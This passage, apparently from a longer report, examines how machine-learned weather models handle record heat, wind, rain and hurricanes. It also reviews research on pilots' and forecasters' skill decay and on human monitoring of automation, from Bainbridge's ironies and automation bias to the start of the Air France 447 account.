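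For heat, the advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the old record, whereas a ceiling on the forecasts would have made it shrink. The advantage grew partly because the physics-based ensemble did so badly. Two days ahead, it forecast the most extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. Avoiding false alarms is useful, because people stop listening to warnings that come to nothing, but it is a different skill from forecasting a record that does occur. About 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records at two days came from cases in which no record fell. On the records that did fall, it scored about the same as the physics-based ensemble.

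### Which dataset counts as the truth

That last result is hard to reconcile with the far lower miss rate that Wessel and colleagues found for the same model. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups scored the model against different estimates of the actual weather. Researchers need such estimates because there isn't a thermometer in every grid cell. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, which comes from an older version of ECMWF's model on a grid of about 31 kilometres. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which comes from a newer version on a 9-kilometre grid and shows more detail around mountains and coasts.

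The two datasets often differ on whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When they switched to ERA5, the learned models no longer led consistently, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight GMT.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also went back to the single-number forecasts for 2020 and scored every model against the same dataset. These are the typical errors two days ahead, on one fixed set of heat records and one fixed set of wind records:

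| | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

GraphCast forecasts heat better than HRES when both are scored against ERA5, the dataset GraphCast was trained on, but worse when they are scored against the operational analysis, which HRES starts from. The other two learned models show the same reversal.

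Zhang and colleagues scored each model against its own dataset, a common practice that avoids penalising a model for differences between datasets. They also ran one check on a common dataset, using a version of GraphCast with extra training on the operational analysis. HRES still did better, even though that training ran to 2021 and so included the test year. The choice of dataset therefore weakens their temperature result but doesn't overturn it.

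Their result for wind is more robust, because HRES had lower errors on wind records whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used. The learned ensembles were also less convincing on wind than on heat. Two days ahead, three of the four improved on the physics-based ensemble by 16 to 19 per cent, while the fourth, a deliberately small model, was 29 per cent worse. Ten days ahead, for winds well above the old record, two of those three were about 5 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed it throughout.

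Neither preprint is conclusive, because both test only 2022. The most extreme heat category in Van Velthoven and colleagues' data contains just 28 cases, some of which probably belong to the same heatwave. ECMWF has also moved its ensemble to a finer grid since 2022. Still, the claim that learned models can't forecast record heat no longer looks tenable. For wind, forecasters have good reason to keep consulting a physics-based model alongside a learned one.

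### Records in one place and records everywhere

A temperature that would set a record in London can be ordinary for a summer afternoon in Seville. A model trained on global data has many examples of 40°C to draw on, so it may only need to predict that such heat will reach England. Almost all of the evidence so far concerns local records like this, so little is known about how well these models forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

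Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created that harder case by training several versions of a learned model called FourCastNet. One version used all the data from 1979 to 2015. Another left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. That cut the data by a quarter, so a third version lost a quarter of its data at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

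The version trained without strong storms forecast everyday weather as well as the others, and its storm tracks were about as good. But it could not produce a Category 5 storm. When a forecast began with a storm that was still weak, the storm strengthened for about a day and then nearly stopped, close to the strongest level in the training data. The model also weakened storms that were already strong. The smaller training set didn't cause these errors, because the version that had data removed at random did fairly well.

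The averaging argument can't explain this, because the versions differed only in their training data. They all learned in the same way and were tested on the same storms, so any tendency to forecast an average would have affected them all.

The result for Hurricane Lee in 2023 is the most worrying for anyone who oversees such a model. Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of it with the version trained without strong storms, varying the starting conditions and the training run, and every forecast showed the storm weakening at first. The forecasts agreed because they shared the same gap in training, but a forecaster would normally take such agreement as a sign of confidence.

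Two other versions of the model were trained without strong storms from just one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Both could still forecast some Category 5 storms in that ocean. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from the model trained on the full data. Training on winter storms outside the tropics, which often have equally low pressure, did not help, probably because those storms get their energy from a different process. The model seems to need examples of the same kind of storm, though these can come from another ocean.

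In April 2024, a storm flooded the desert area around Dubai with 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the most in the training data for that area. Even so, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model both forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

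To find out how GraphCast forecast the Dubai rainfall, the researchers trained it further on altered data that capped rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres in 12 hours. The new version still forecast the winds and pressure correctly, but its rainfall forecast dropped to just over 30 millimetres. The original forecast had evidently relied on heavier storms elsewhere. The experiment is a little harsher than removing those storms, because it trained the model on false rainfall totals, so it can't show what GraphCast would have forecast if its training data had contained no heavier storms.

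Models can also underpredict extreme rain when their training data includes similar storms. The researchers picked the five wettest storms of a similar kind from 2020 to 2023, with 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data contained one with 126 millimetres, yet its five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at only 30 to 60. Part of the reason is that heavy rain falls in small areas, and a model that puts it slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the rain where it fell and once for forecasting rain where it didn't. Training can reduce that penalty by teaching the model to blur its forecasts, spreading lighter rain over a wider area. The effect is clear in FuXi's forecasts for Dubai, which gave about 25 millimetres five days ahead but 44 one day ahead.

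### Hurricanes that come out too weak

Blurring matters even more for hurricanes, whose strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. This helps to explain why ECMWF's learned model, which did well on Dubai, had no skill on hurricane intensity in 2025. It had learned from data that smooth out this ring, so even if it reproduced those data perfectly, its storms would be too weak. In a conference talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues cited findings that other learned models had smaller track errors than HRES but larger intensity errors than operational physics-based forecasts.

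If a model always forecasts storms 30 knots too weak, a forecaster can correct for this by adding 30 knots. That correction doesn't help much if the model only misses sudden changes, because it would make the forecasts for steady storms too strong.

Better training data help more. DeepMind's hurricane model also learned from records of past storms, and *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it forecasts intensity better than specialised physics-based models such as HAFS, the US government's regional hurricane model. So poor intensity forecasts aren't inherent to learned models. But the storm records include many very strong storms, so this result doesn't answer the question Sun and colleagues raised. Nobody knows how the model would handle a hurricane stronger than any in those records.

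Forecasters also lose one of their usual ways of spotting a bad forecast. In a real hurricane, above the lowest layer of air, the inward force of the pressure nearly balances the tendency of the spinning air to fly outwards:

pressure force = wind² ÷ distance from centre + (effect of the Earth's rotation × wind)

Very low pressure at a storm's centre should come with strong winds around it, so a forecast that pairs it with only moderate winds has something wrong. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's storms broke this rule within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even in the version trained on the full data, which forecast storm strength fairly well. A mismatch is therefore little help in judging whether a particular forecast from this model is bad.

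### Every forecast needs a starting point

Most learned models still start from an estimate of the present atmosphere that a physics-based system produces. In Wessel and colleagues' main comparison, the learned ensembles and the physics-based ensemble all started from ECMWF's estimate. Researchers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, but these are new. Learned models are also trained on ERA5, which comes from a physics-based model. A weather service might be tempted to drop its physics-based model because learned models are much cheaper to run, but the next generation of learned models depends on a physics-based one for both training and daily forecasts.

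Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, says in a KIT press release (2026) that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. This is still true of the whole system that produces the forecasts, but it is too strong a claim about forecast accuracy, given the evidence on heat.

No model of either kind can make up for missing measurements. In data assimilation, if K is again the weight on a new measurement and b the typical error of the background forecast, the typical error of the combined estimate is

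b × √(1 − K)

Suppose the background has a typical error of 1°C and a good thermometer has a typical error of 0.5°C. K is then 0.8, and the combined estimate has a typical error of about 0.45°C. If the thermometer fails, the typical error rises to 1°C, more than twice as much. In practice, neighbouring instruments partly make up for the lost reading, but over oceans and in poor countries there may be none.

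The pandemic made this a practical concern in 2020, when most airliners stopped flying and so stopped reporting the wind and temperature around them. In an earlier ECMWF test, leaving out all aircraft data made short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising height up to 15 per cent less accurate. That test used a physics-based model, but a learned model that starts from the same estimate of the current weather would start with the same extra error.

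## Do pilots and forecasters lose skill when machines do the work?

When an autopilot disconnects or a weather model goes wrong, a person has to do work the machine normally does. Pilots who seldom fly by hand may fly less precisely. Even pilots who still handle the aircraft well may struggle to keep track of where it is and what comes next. Newcomers who have always worked with the machine may never have learned either skill. Researchers have tested airline pilots' hand-flying several times, but their ability to keep track of a flight much less often. Nobody seems to have measured any of this in weather forecasters.

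### Flying by hand

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator straight after a routine licence check. The pilots flew an approach by hand in a crosswind with one engine off and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. Low cloud then forced them to abandon the landing and climb away. Examiners rated 78 per cent of the pilots as good and 22 per cent as tolerable but noticeably weaker.

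These pilots flew better, at least on some measures, if they had flown more approaches by hand in the past month. Their total flying hours did not predict how well they flew. Pilots with more recent practice held a steadier speed on the approach, though the correlation of 0.44 means that practice explains only about a fifth of the variation between them. Twelve of Ebbatson's 74 or so measures of performance showed a significant correlation, when about four would be expected to by chance alone. But pilots often decide when to switch off the autopilot, and those who already fly well by hand may do it more.

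A comparison of short-haul and long-haul pilots avoids much of this problem, because schedules largely determine how many landings each pilot makes. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots whom a European airline picked at random. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the same flights in more detail. In the test, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and with cloud down to 270 feet. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous month, and the long-haul pilots only two to four. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

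*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, reports on 57 pilots who seem to come from the same set of experiments. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits for a licence test, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers, even though the captains had about 15,000 flying hours each and the first officers about 3,400.

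The captains were also about 20 years older. Age probably isn't the main explanation, because the larger study had captains and first officers on both fleets and still found that fleet mattered most. The difference in aircraft is harder to rule out. The long-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A340, which weighs over four times as much as the short-haul pilots' A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the A340 may be steadier in gusts, but a better study would follow the same pilots as they moved from one fleet to the other.

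Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that hand-flying skills had held up better. They tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, only two of whom ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. While descending to the airport without either aid, the pilots left their assigned course in 1 of 48 tasks. They missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 15 per cent of tasks, compared with 8 per cent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

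These results conflict less than they appear to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every small deviation. The 747 pilots were also volunteers, and pilots who doubt their hand-flying are less likely to volunteer for a test of it. Pilots who rarely fly by hand can still control an airliner, but many do so less accurately, and some would fail a licence test.

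The 747 pilots had the most trouble when the automation was only partly off. After an abandoned landing, they missed their target speed in 12 of 32 tasks when they steered by hand but left the autothrottle on. With all the automation off, they missed it in 2 of 32. Practice with some of the automation on may therefore need as much attention as practice without any.

Newer evidence is weaker. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that at one airline outside Europe, 25 to 30 per cent of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. That is poor technique in an airliner, but without older data from the same airline, nobody can tell whether it is getting worse. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, counts 73 cases of airline crews losing control in flight between 2010 and 2024.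 In 41 of them, reports cited weak handling, late recognition of the problem or wrong control inputs. Surprise and poor initial training can also cause all of these, so skill decay might explain at most 41 of the cases.

### Knowing where the aircraft is

Casner and colleagues also made their pilots navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons on the ground and a paper chart. All 16 had learned to do this early in their careers, and none still practised it.

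Fifteen pilots remembered how to tune a beacon and fly to it, but the group had more trouble deciding what to do next. Four did not descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven were at least two nautical miles off when they thought they had reached the point for abandoning the approach, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

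The researchers then gave the pilots faulty instruments and switched off the usual fault warnings. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it more than 300 feet away from their intended altitude, although other altimeters were correct. In another test, every airspeed reading was false, which is a more severe version of the fault that began the Air France 447 accident. Fifteen pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

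A real crew would probably do better, because the second pilot in the simulator had instructions not to point out problems. Casner and colleagues also tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that anyone had got worse. They describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Hand skills held up well, but memory for procedures and awareness of position declined significantly.

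Today's pilots don't stop flying for four months, and they could maintain their navigation skills by checking each step the computer takes. Pilots who more often reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work and lost the skill through disuse. But people whose minds wander easily may always have been weaker navigators.

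### Skills that newcomers never learn

Every pilot in the NASA study had once flown extensively on basic instruments. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring finding, that hand-flying skills survive years of neglect, may not hold if airlines cut back on that early training.

Many older pilots learned on aircraft they had to fly by hand. Some of the younger pilots in Ebbatson's sample had also started on older types, at small airlines or cargo carriers, and had spent less than 200 hours on highly automated aircraft. Fewer pilots can start this way as airlines retire those older types. In the survey of about two dozen airlines that Halldale reports, one training manager said that less experienced pilots practise hand-flying less than experienced ones do. If that impression is right, the pilots with the most to learn are getting less practice than their colleagues.

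Newcomers may also find it harder to notice what they lack, because they have no earlier skill to compare with. Among Ebbatson's more experienced pilots, 77 per cent thought that flying automated aircraft had weakened their hand-flying. Even experienced pilots can misjudge their own skill. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested airline pilots on basic instrument flying, and they performed below the standard for their own licence. Haslbeck and colleagues note that these pilots had rated themselves more highly than they flew. A direct test would compare pilots of the same age and recent practice who had trained on different aircraft. This gets harder to do each year, because fewer young pilots have flown anything other than automated aircraft.

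### Snellman's warning to forecasters

The best-known warning about forecasters came from Leonard Snellman, a senior scientist in the US National Weather Service. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he described a "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters stopped practising meteorology and passed on whatever the computer produced. In *Whither the Weather Analysis and Forecasting Process?* (2003), Lance Bosart argued that forecasters who rely on models instead of thinking for themselves on ordinary days are likely to fail badly when the weather is unusual. Both men drew on long experience of forecasting, but neither tested how well forecasters could do without guidance.

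*Competence in Weather Forecasting* (2004), by the psychologists Rebecca Pliske, Beth Crandall and Gary Klein, drew on interviews with US military and civilian forecasters. The best forecasters formed their own picture of the atmosphere from observations, then used the models to test it. Weaker ones followed a fixed routine or relied on the computer's forecast. Forming an independent picture may help forecasters keep their skill, but the interviews don't establish this, because a forecaster already needs a good deal of skill before the practice is worth the time.

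Weather services have kept forecast scores for decades, but these can't show whether forecasters have lost skill. Suppose that guidance once missed the temperature by 3°C on average and forecasters missed it by 2.5°C, while today both miss it by 1.5°C. Forecasters would no longer be improving on the guidance, yet their forecasts would be more accurate than before. We still wouldn't know how large their errors would be without guidance. The public has certainly gained from better forecasts since Snellman wrote, whether or not forecasters' unaided skill has declined.

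Learned weather models could make the problem worse by being right more often, because forecasters then have fewer reasons to work out a different answer. Some, like DeepMind's hurricane model, also give forecasters less to reason about. Old checks, such as comparing a storm's central pressure with its winds, may also stop working. Forecasters will have to learn how the new models fail, which older training doesn't teach.

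### How to measure it in forecasters

The closest example comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors performing colonoscopies at clinics that had introduced AI to help them find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why critics doubt that the doctors had lost skill. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect the result, the study had only 19 doctors, and their detection of advanced growths did not clearly fall.

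Weather researchers could avoid those faults, because they can give every forecaster the same archived weather data. They might recruit 80 forecasters at offices about to adopt machine-learning guidance. Before the change, each would forecast 30 past days from observations alone, without knowing the dates. Half the offices, chosen at random, would then have all their forecasters once a week write a forecast before looking at the models. The other offices would work as usual. All 80 forecasters would repeat the test each year on new days of similar difficulty.

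If the average error rose from 3.0°C to 3.6°C in the ordinary offices, and from 3.0°C to 3.1°C in the practising ones, practice would have prevented 0.5°C of the 0.6°C increase. The same design would work for trainees, with half of them learning to forecast from observations before they saw a model. It would take a few days of each person's time a year and put no real forecast at risk.

### Does it matter if the machine will soon do everything?

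People often lose skills without harm, as airlines found when they stopped carrying navigators. If machines will soon handle the hard cases too, keeping people in practice may be wasted effort.

This argument works for a skill that nobody will need again. It is weaker while the machine still hands over difficult cases, even if it does so less and less often. Suppose an autopilot hands control back in trouble on 10 of every million flights, and crews fail to cope with one in ten of those cases. That makes one accident per million flights. A better autopilot hands back control on only five flights, but by now crews are so out of practice that they fail in three cases out of ten:

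accidents per million flights = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5

The better machine has made this kind of accident more common. Hand-backs would have to fall to about three per million flights to offset the loss of skill. The machine might still be worth having because it prevents other accidents, but improving it doesn't automatically make up for lost skill. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed to the same difficulty in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

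*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how a sensible organisation could end up in this position. It models an employer that pays to keep its staff in practice at finding errors while an automatic checker looks for the same errors. With a fairly poor checker, staff and machine together find 86.8 per cent of errors, and detection falls to 75 per cent when the checker first fails. With a much better checker they find 99.3 per cent, so the employer stops paying for practice, and detection falls to 21.5 per cent when the checker fails. These figures depend on costs that Gan and Gan assumed rather than took from a real employer. But the model shows that skill can disappear without complacency, since this employer foresees the loss and accepts it.

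Retraining people after a problem appears takes too long to be a safeguard. Suppose a weather service always needs ten people who can forecast without guidance, but it loses a tenth of that ability each year and new trainees aren't ready until the fourth year. By Gan and Gan's reasoning, the service must start with 10 ÷ 0.9³, or about 14 people, to have enough left after three years of losses.

The in-between period in aviation is likely to last for decades. An airliner delivered this year could still be flying in the 2050s, a pilot hired at 25 can work until 65, and regulators are not moving towards smaller crews. Skills that looked obsolete can also become useful again. Interference with satellite navigation near war zones has forced crews to navigate by ground beacons, the task that most of Casner's pilots failed.

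Forecasting is changing faster than flying, and less evenly. Computers already match people at forecasting routine temperatures, so it does a weather service little harm if its staff can no longer beat the computer guidance on them. But forecasters have recently done better than the models at predicting the rapid intensification of hurricanes, so a service could spend its training time on that instead.

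### Flying by hand on ordinary flights

The simplest remedy for pilots is to switch off the autopilot more often when the weather is good and the airport is quiet. The studies of recent practice support this, but they only compare pilots who happened to practise more with those who practised less. No trial has assigned some crews to extra hand-flying and tested whether they improved.

The type of practice matters too. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough to keep pilots sharp at reading the instruments, because the flight director has already calculated where to steer. Flying the last few miles by hand also gives little practice at navigation.

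Practising with passengers on board carries some risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who decided to fly by hand into East Midlands airport in England in fairly good weather. They had not selected the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft was slightly high. They switched the flight director off and tried to continue, but let the speed fall too far and landed so hard that the tail struck the runway. The aircraft had been sound and the autopilot could have handled the flight, but the landing caused serious damage. Accidents like this are also the reason to practise, since a crew with better hand-flying skills would have recovered easily.

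Regulators mostly encourage hand-flying without requiring much of it. In 2013, the FAA began urging airlines to include it in normal flights. According to Gan and Gan, US government auditors found three years later that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. EASA's June 2025 guidance recommends that pilots assess the risk before flying by hand. Halldale reports that many airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying on passenger flights, and that some pilots avoid it because their airline's flight-data monitoring might flag a deviation. An airline that wants its pilots to practise therefore has to tell them that small errors in good weather won't count against them.

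US rules require pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The long-haul pilots in the European study were making roughly seven to ten landings in that time, and still flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. Three may be enough for basic safety, but it is too few to preserve precision. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting long-haul crews fly some short-haul trips as well, which would complicate rosters but add real landings. The rule for US nuclear reactor operators is much stricter. They must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to it.

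Nobody knows exactly how often airline pilots need to practise. Leonidov estimates it with a standard formula for forgetting:

skill remaining = starting skill × e^(−λt)

Here t is the time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. If people lose 30 per cent of a skill in four months, they fall to 80 per cent of their starting level in two and a half months. If they lose only 10 per cent in four months, the same fall takes eight and a half months. People would need to practise several times a year at the first rate, while an annual check might almost be enough at the second. Leonidov uses the 30 per cent figure for mental skills and attributes it to Casner and colleagues, but their paper contains no such measurement, so any practice timetable based on it is a guess.

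### Training for surprises

A simulator lets pilots practise things that would be dangerous in flight, such as recovering from a stall or an extreme bank. It can't fully reproduce real weather or fatigue. Faults are also less of a shock in a simulator, partly because pilots know that something is about to go wrong.

Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary simulator sessions preserve skill. All the pilots in the 57-pilot study had four simulator events a year, and many long-haul captains still flew imprecisely. But the captains' last two sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the short-haul first officers had practised flying by hand. This practice, as well as their extra landings, may have contributed to the first officers' advantage.

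How pilots practise diagnosing faults seems to matter more than whether they practise. The 747 pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better on the faulty instruments than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn to recognise those but don't learn to investigate new ones. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had trained on varied faults, without knowing what was coming, coped better with a surprise than pilots who had trained on predictable ones. The study was small, and they tested the pilots soon after training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

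Bad training can be worse than none. In November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 flew into turbulence from another aircraft soon after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder so hard from side to side that the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. US investigators found that the airline's training in recovering from upsets had contributed to the crash. Since then, airlines and regulators have paid more attention to whether simulators behave realistically in extreme manoeuvres. Mental skills are safer and cheaper to practise. For example, a pilot can rehearse navigation on an ordinary computer.

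### Forecasting before looking at the models

Forecasters can practise every day at almost no risk. They write down a forecast from observations alone, then consult the models and issue the best forecast they can. The public never sees the first forecast, and forecasters can check it against the actual weather within hours or days. Snellman promoted a related routine, the "forecast funnel", in which forecasters study the weather across the whole hemisphere before working down to their own area.

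No trial has shown that practising forecasts from observations alone prevents skill decay. It should help most with forecasts for the next few hours, and with judging whether a model has started from an accurate picture of the atmosphere. Beyond a day or two, a person working this way is far less accurate than any modern model, so practising five-day forecasts would teach little forecasting skill.

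The exercise takes perhaps half an hour from a shift, which an office can't spare during a tornado outbreak. It could also make forecasts less accurate if forecasters become attached to their first answer. Suppose someone writes down a high of 30°C, the guidance gives 34°C, and they settle on 32°C. If the guidance is usually within a degree of the actual high, that compromise will usually make the official forecast worse. An office can check for this by recording all three numbers and comparing them with the actual high. If the compromises are less accurate than the guidance month after month, forecasters should keep doing the exercise but issue the guidance.

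## Can a person reliably catch the errors of a machine that is usually right?

Regular practice maintains a skill, but a pilot or forecaster also has to notice when the machine needs correcting. The machine may run for months without a serious error, then make one while that person is busy with something else. People catch some of these errors, miss others, and sometimes "correct" a machine that was right. When the machine is very reliable, these mistaken corrections can outnumber the useful ones.

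### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why such errors are hard to catch, writing mainly about industrial plants, with examples from the cockpit. She begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and gives as much of their work as possible to a computer. But designers make mistakes too, and operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, whether or not those suit a person. Operators also have to watch the computer and take over when it goes wrong.

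A person taking over from an automated system needs manual skills, which fade without use, and knowledge of how the system behaves. Bainbridge doubted that people could get this knowledge in a classroom, because they learn it by trying things and seeing the results. The person taking over also needs to know what the system is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm has to act on whatever information is immediately available. The job also requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

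Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth and concluded that nobody can effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Bainbridge's deeper objection is that checking the computer's decisions is "an impossible task", because the computer is there to make better and faster decisions than the operator. The operator can't repeat its calculations in time to check them, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it's unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

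The objection that people cannot effectively monitor a reliable machine is too strong as a general claim. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported each time it made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each later one, so they got worse but still caught most of them. The objection also applies less to pilots, who can check the autopilot against their instruments, than to forecasters.

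Bainbridge also warned that a good control system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and she argued that automatic systems should therefore fail obviously. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* gives an example from two years later, when China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, had engine trouble over the Pacific. The autopilot kept countering the uneven thrust until it had little control left. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control.

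### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers call it "complacency" when people check a machine too little because it seems to be working. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested for it with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. For four 30-minute sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed at a constant high or low level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

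After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths for people using a system whose reliability kept changing. Some of the constant systems performed poorly, so people seem to have relaxed because the system was predictable, and not only because it was accurate. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly everything. Competing tasks, which pilots nearly always have, therefore made a large difference, at least over half an hour.

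Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives no alert, without checking other evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test of 80 students on a simulation with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always right.

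These are the average numbers of correct responses. Subtracting the first column from the last gives the middle one:

| | 88 events on which the aid was right | 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | All 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 83.0 | 5.6 | 88.7 |
| Without the aid | 71.9 | 11.8 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed its false advice about four times in six. They still did better overall, because the aid was usually right. At the success rates in the table, the aid would lower overall performance only if it failed on more than about a fifth of events.

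The students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so overrating it was not why they followed it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had stopped looking.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did telling students that they must check the aid's advice or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of times they followed false advice from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. The result for pairs shows that two people can miss the same thing when both rely on the same machine. It doesn't show that a second pilot is useless, because the "co-pilots"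 were students who were also doing multiplication problems.

Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. The pilots missed more than half of the automation failures that came without an alert. When a computer message falsely reported an engine fire, nearly all of them shut down the engine, although the other engine indications were normal. In interviews afterwards, pilots tended to remember other signs of fire that had not been there.

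Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. That is only a correlation, and perhaps careful pilots also tend to feel more accountable.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people notice a fault sooner when they fly by hand or when they watch an autopilot, according to a review by MITRE, a US research organisation. A pilot flying by hand can feel the controls respond oddly, but is also busier.

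Designers usually have to decide how much to automate rather than whether to automate. Eighteen experiments from 1990 onwards compared at least two degrees of automation. As automation increased, performance generally improved while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of +0.51, where +1 would mean improvement with every step up in automation) and got worse when people had to take over after it failed (−0.34). Both effects were stronger when the machine went from presenting information to choosing what to do (+0.68 and −0.90). In a forecast office, this is roughly the difference between highlighting a patch of dry air near a storm and supplying the finished track. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 comes from very few experiments.

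Johnson (2025) sees a clear trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failures. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform with a complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Most of the 18 experiments tested students on simplified tasks, so their numbers shouldn't be applied directly to an airliner. But the airline pilots in Mosier's simulator made the same kinds of error as the students, so the problem isn't confined to beginners.

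### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The aircraft had three probes to measure airspeed, but they were all of the same type, and ice crystals blocked them together. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection.

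The crew noticed this failure at once. An alarm sounded, one co-pilot said he had the controls, and about ten seconds later the other said they had lost the speeds. The aircraft was flying normally, and the speed readings came back within about a minute. The procedure was to hold a set nose angle and engine power, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet and slowed down. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it.

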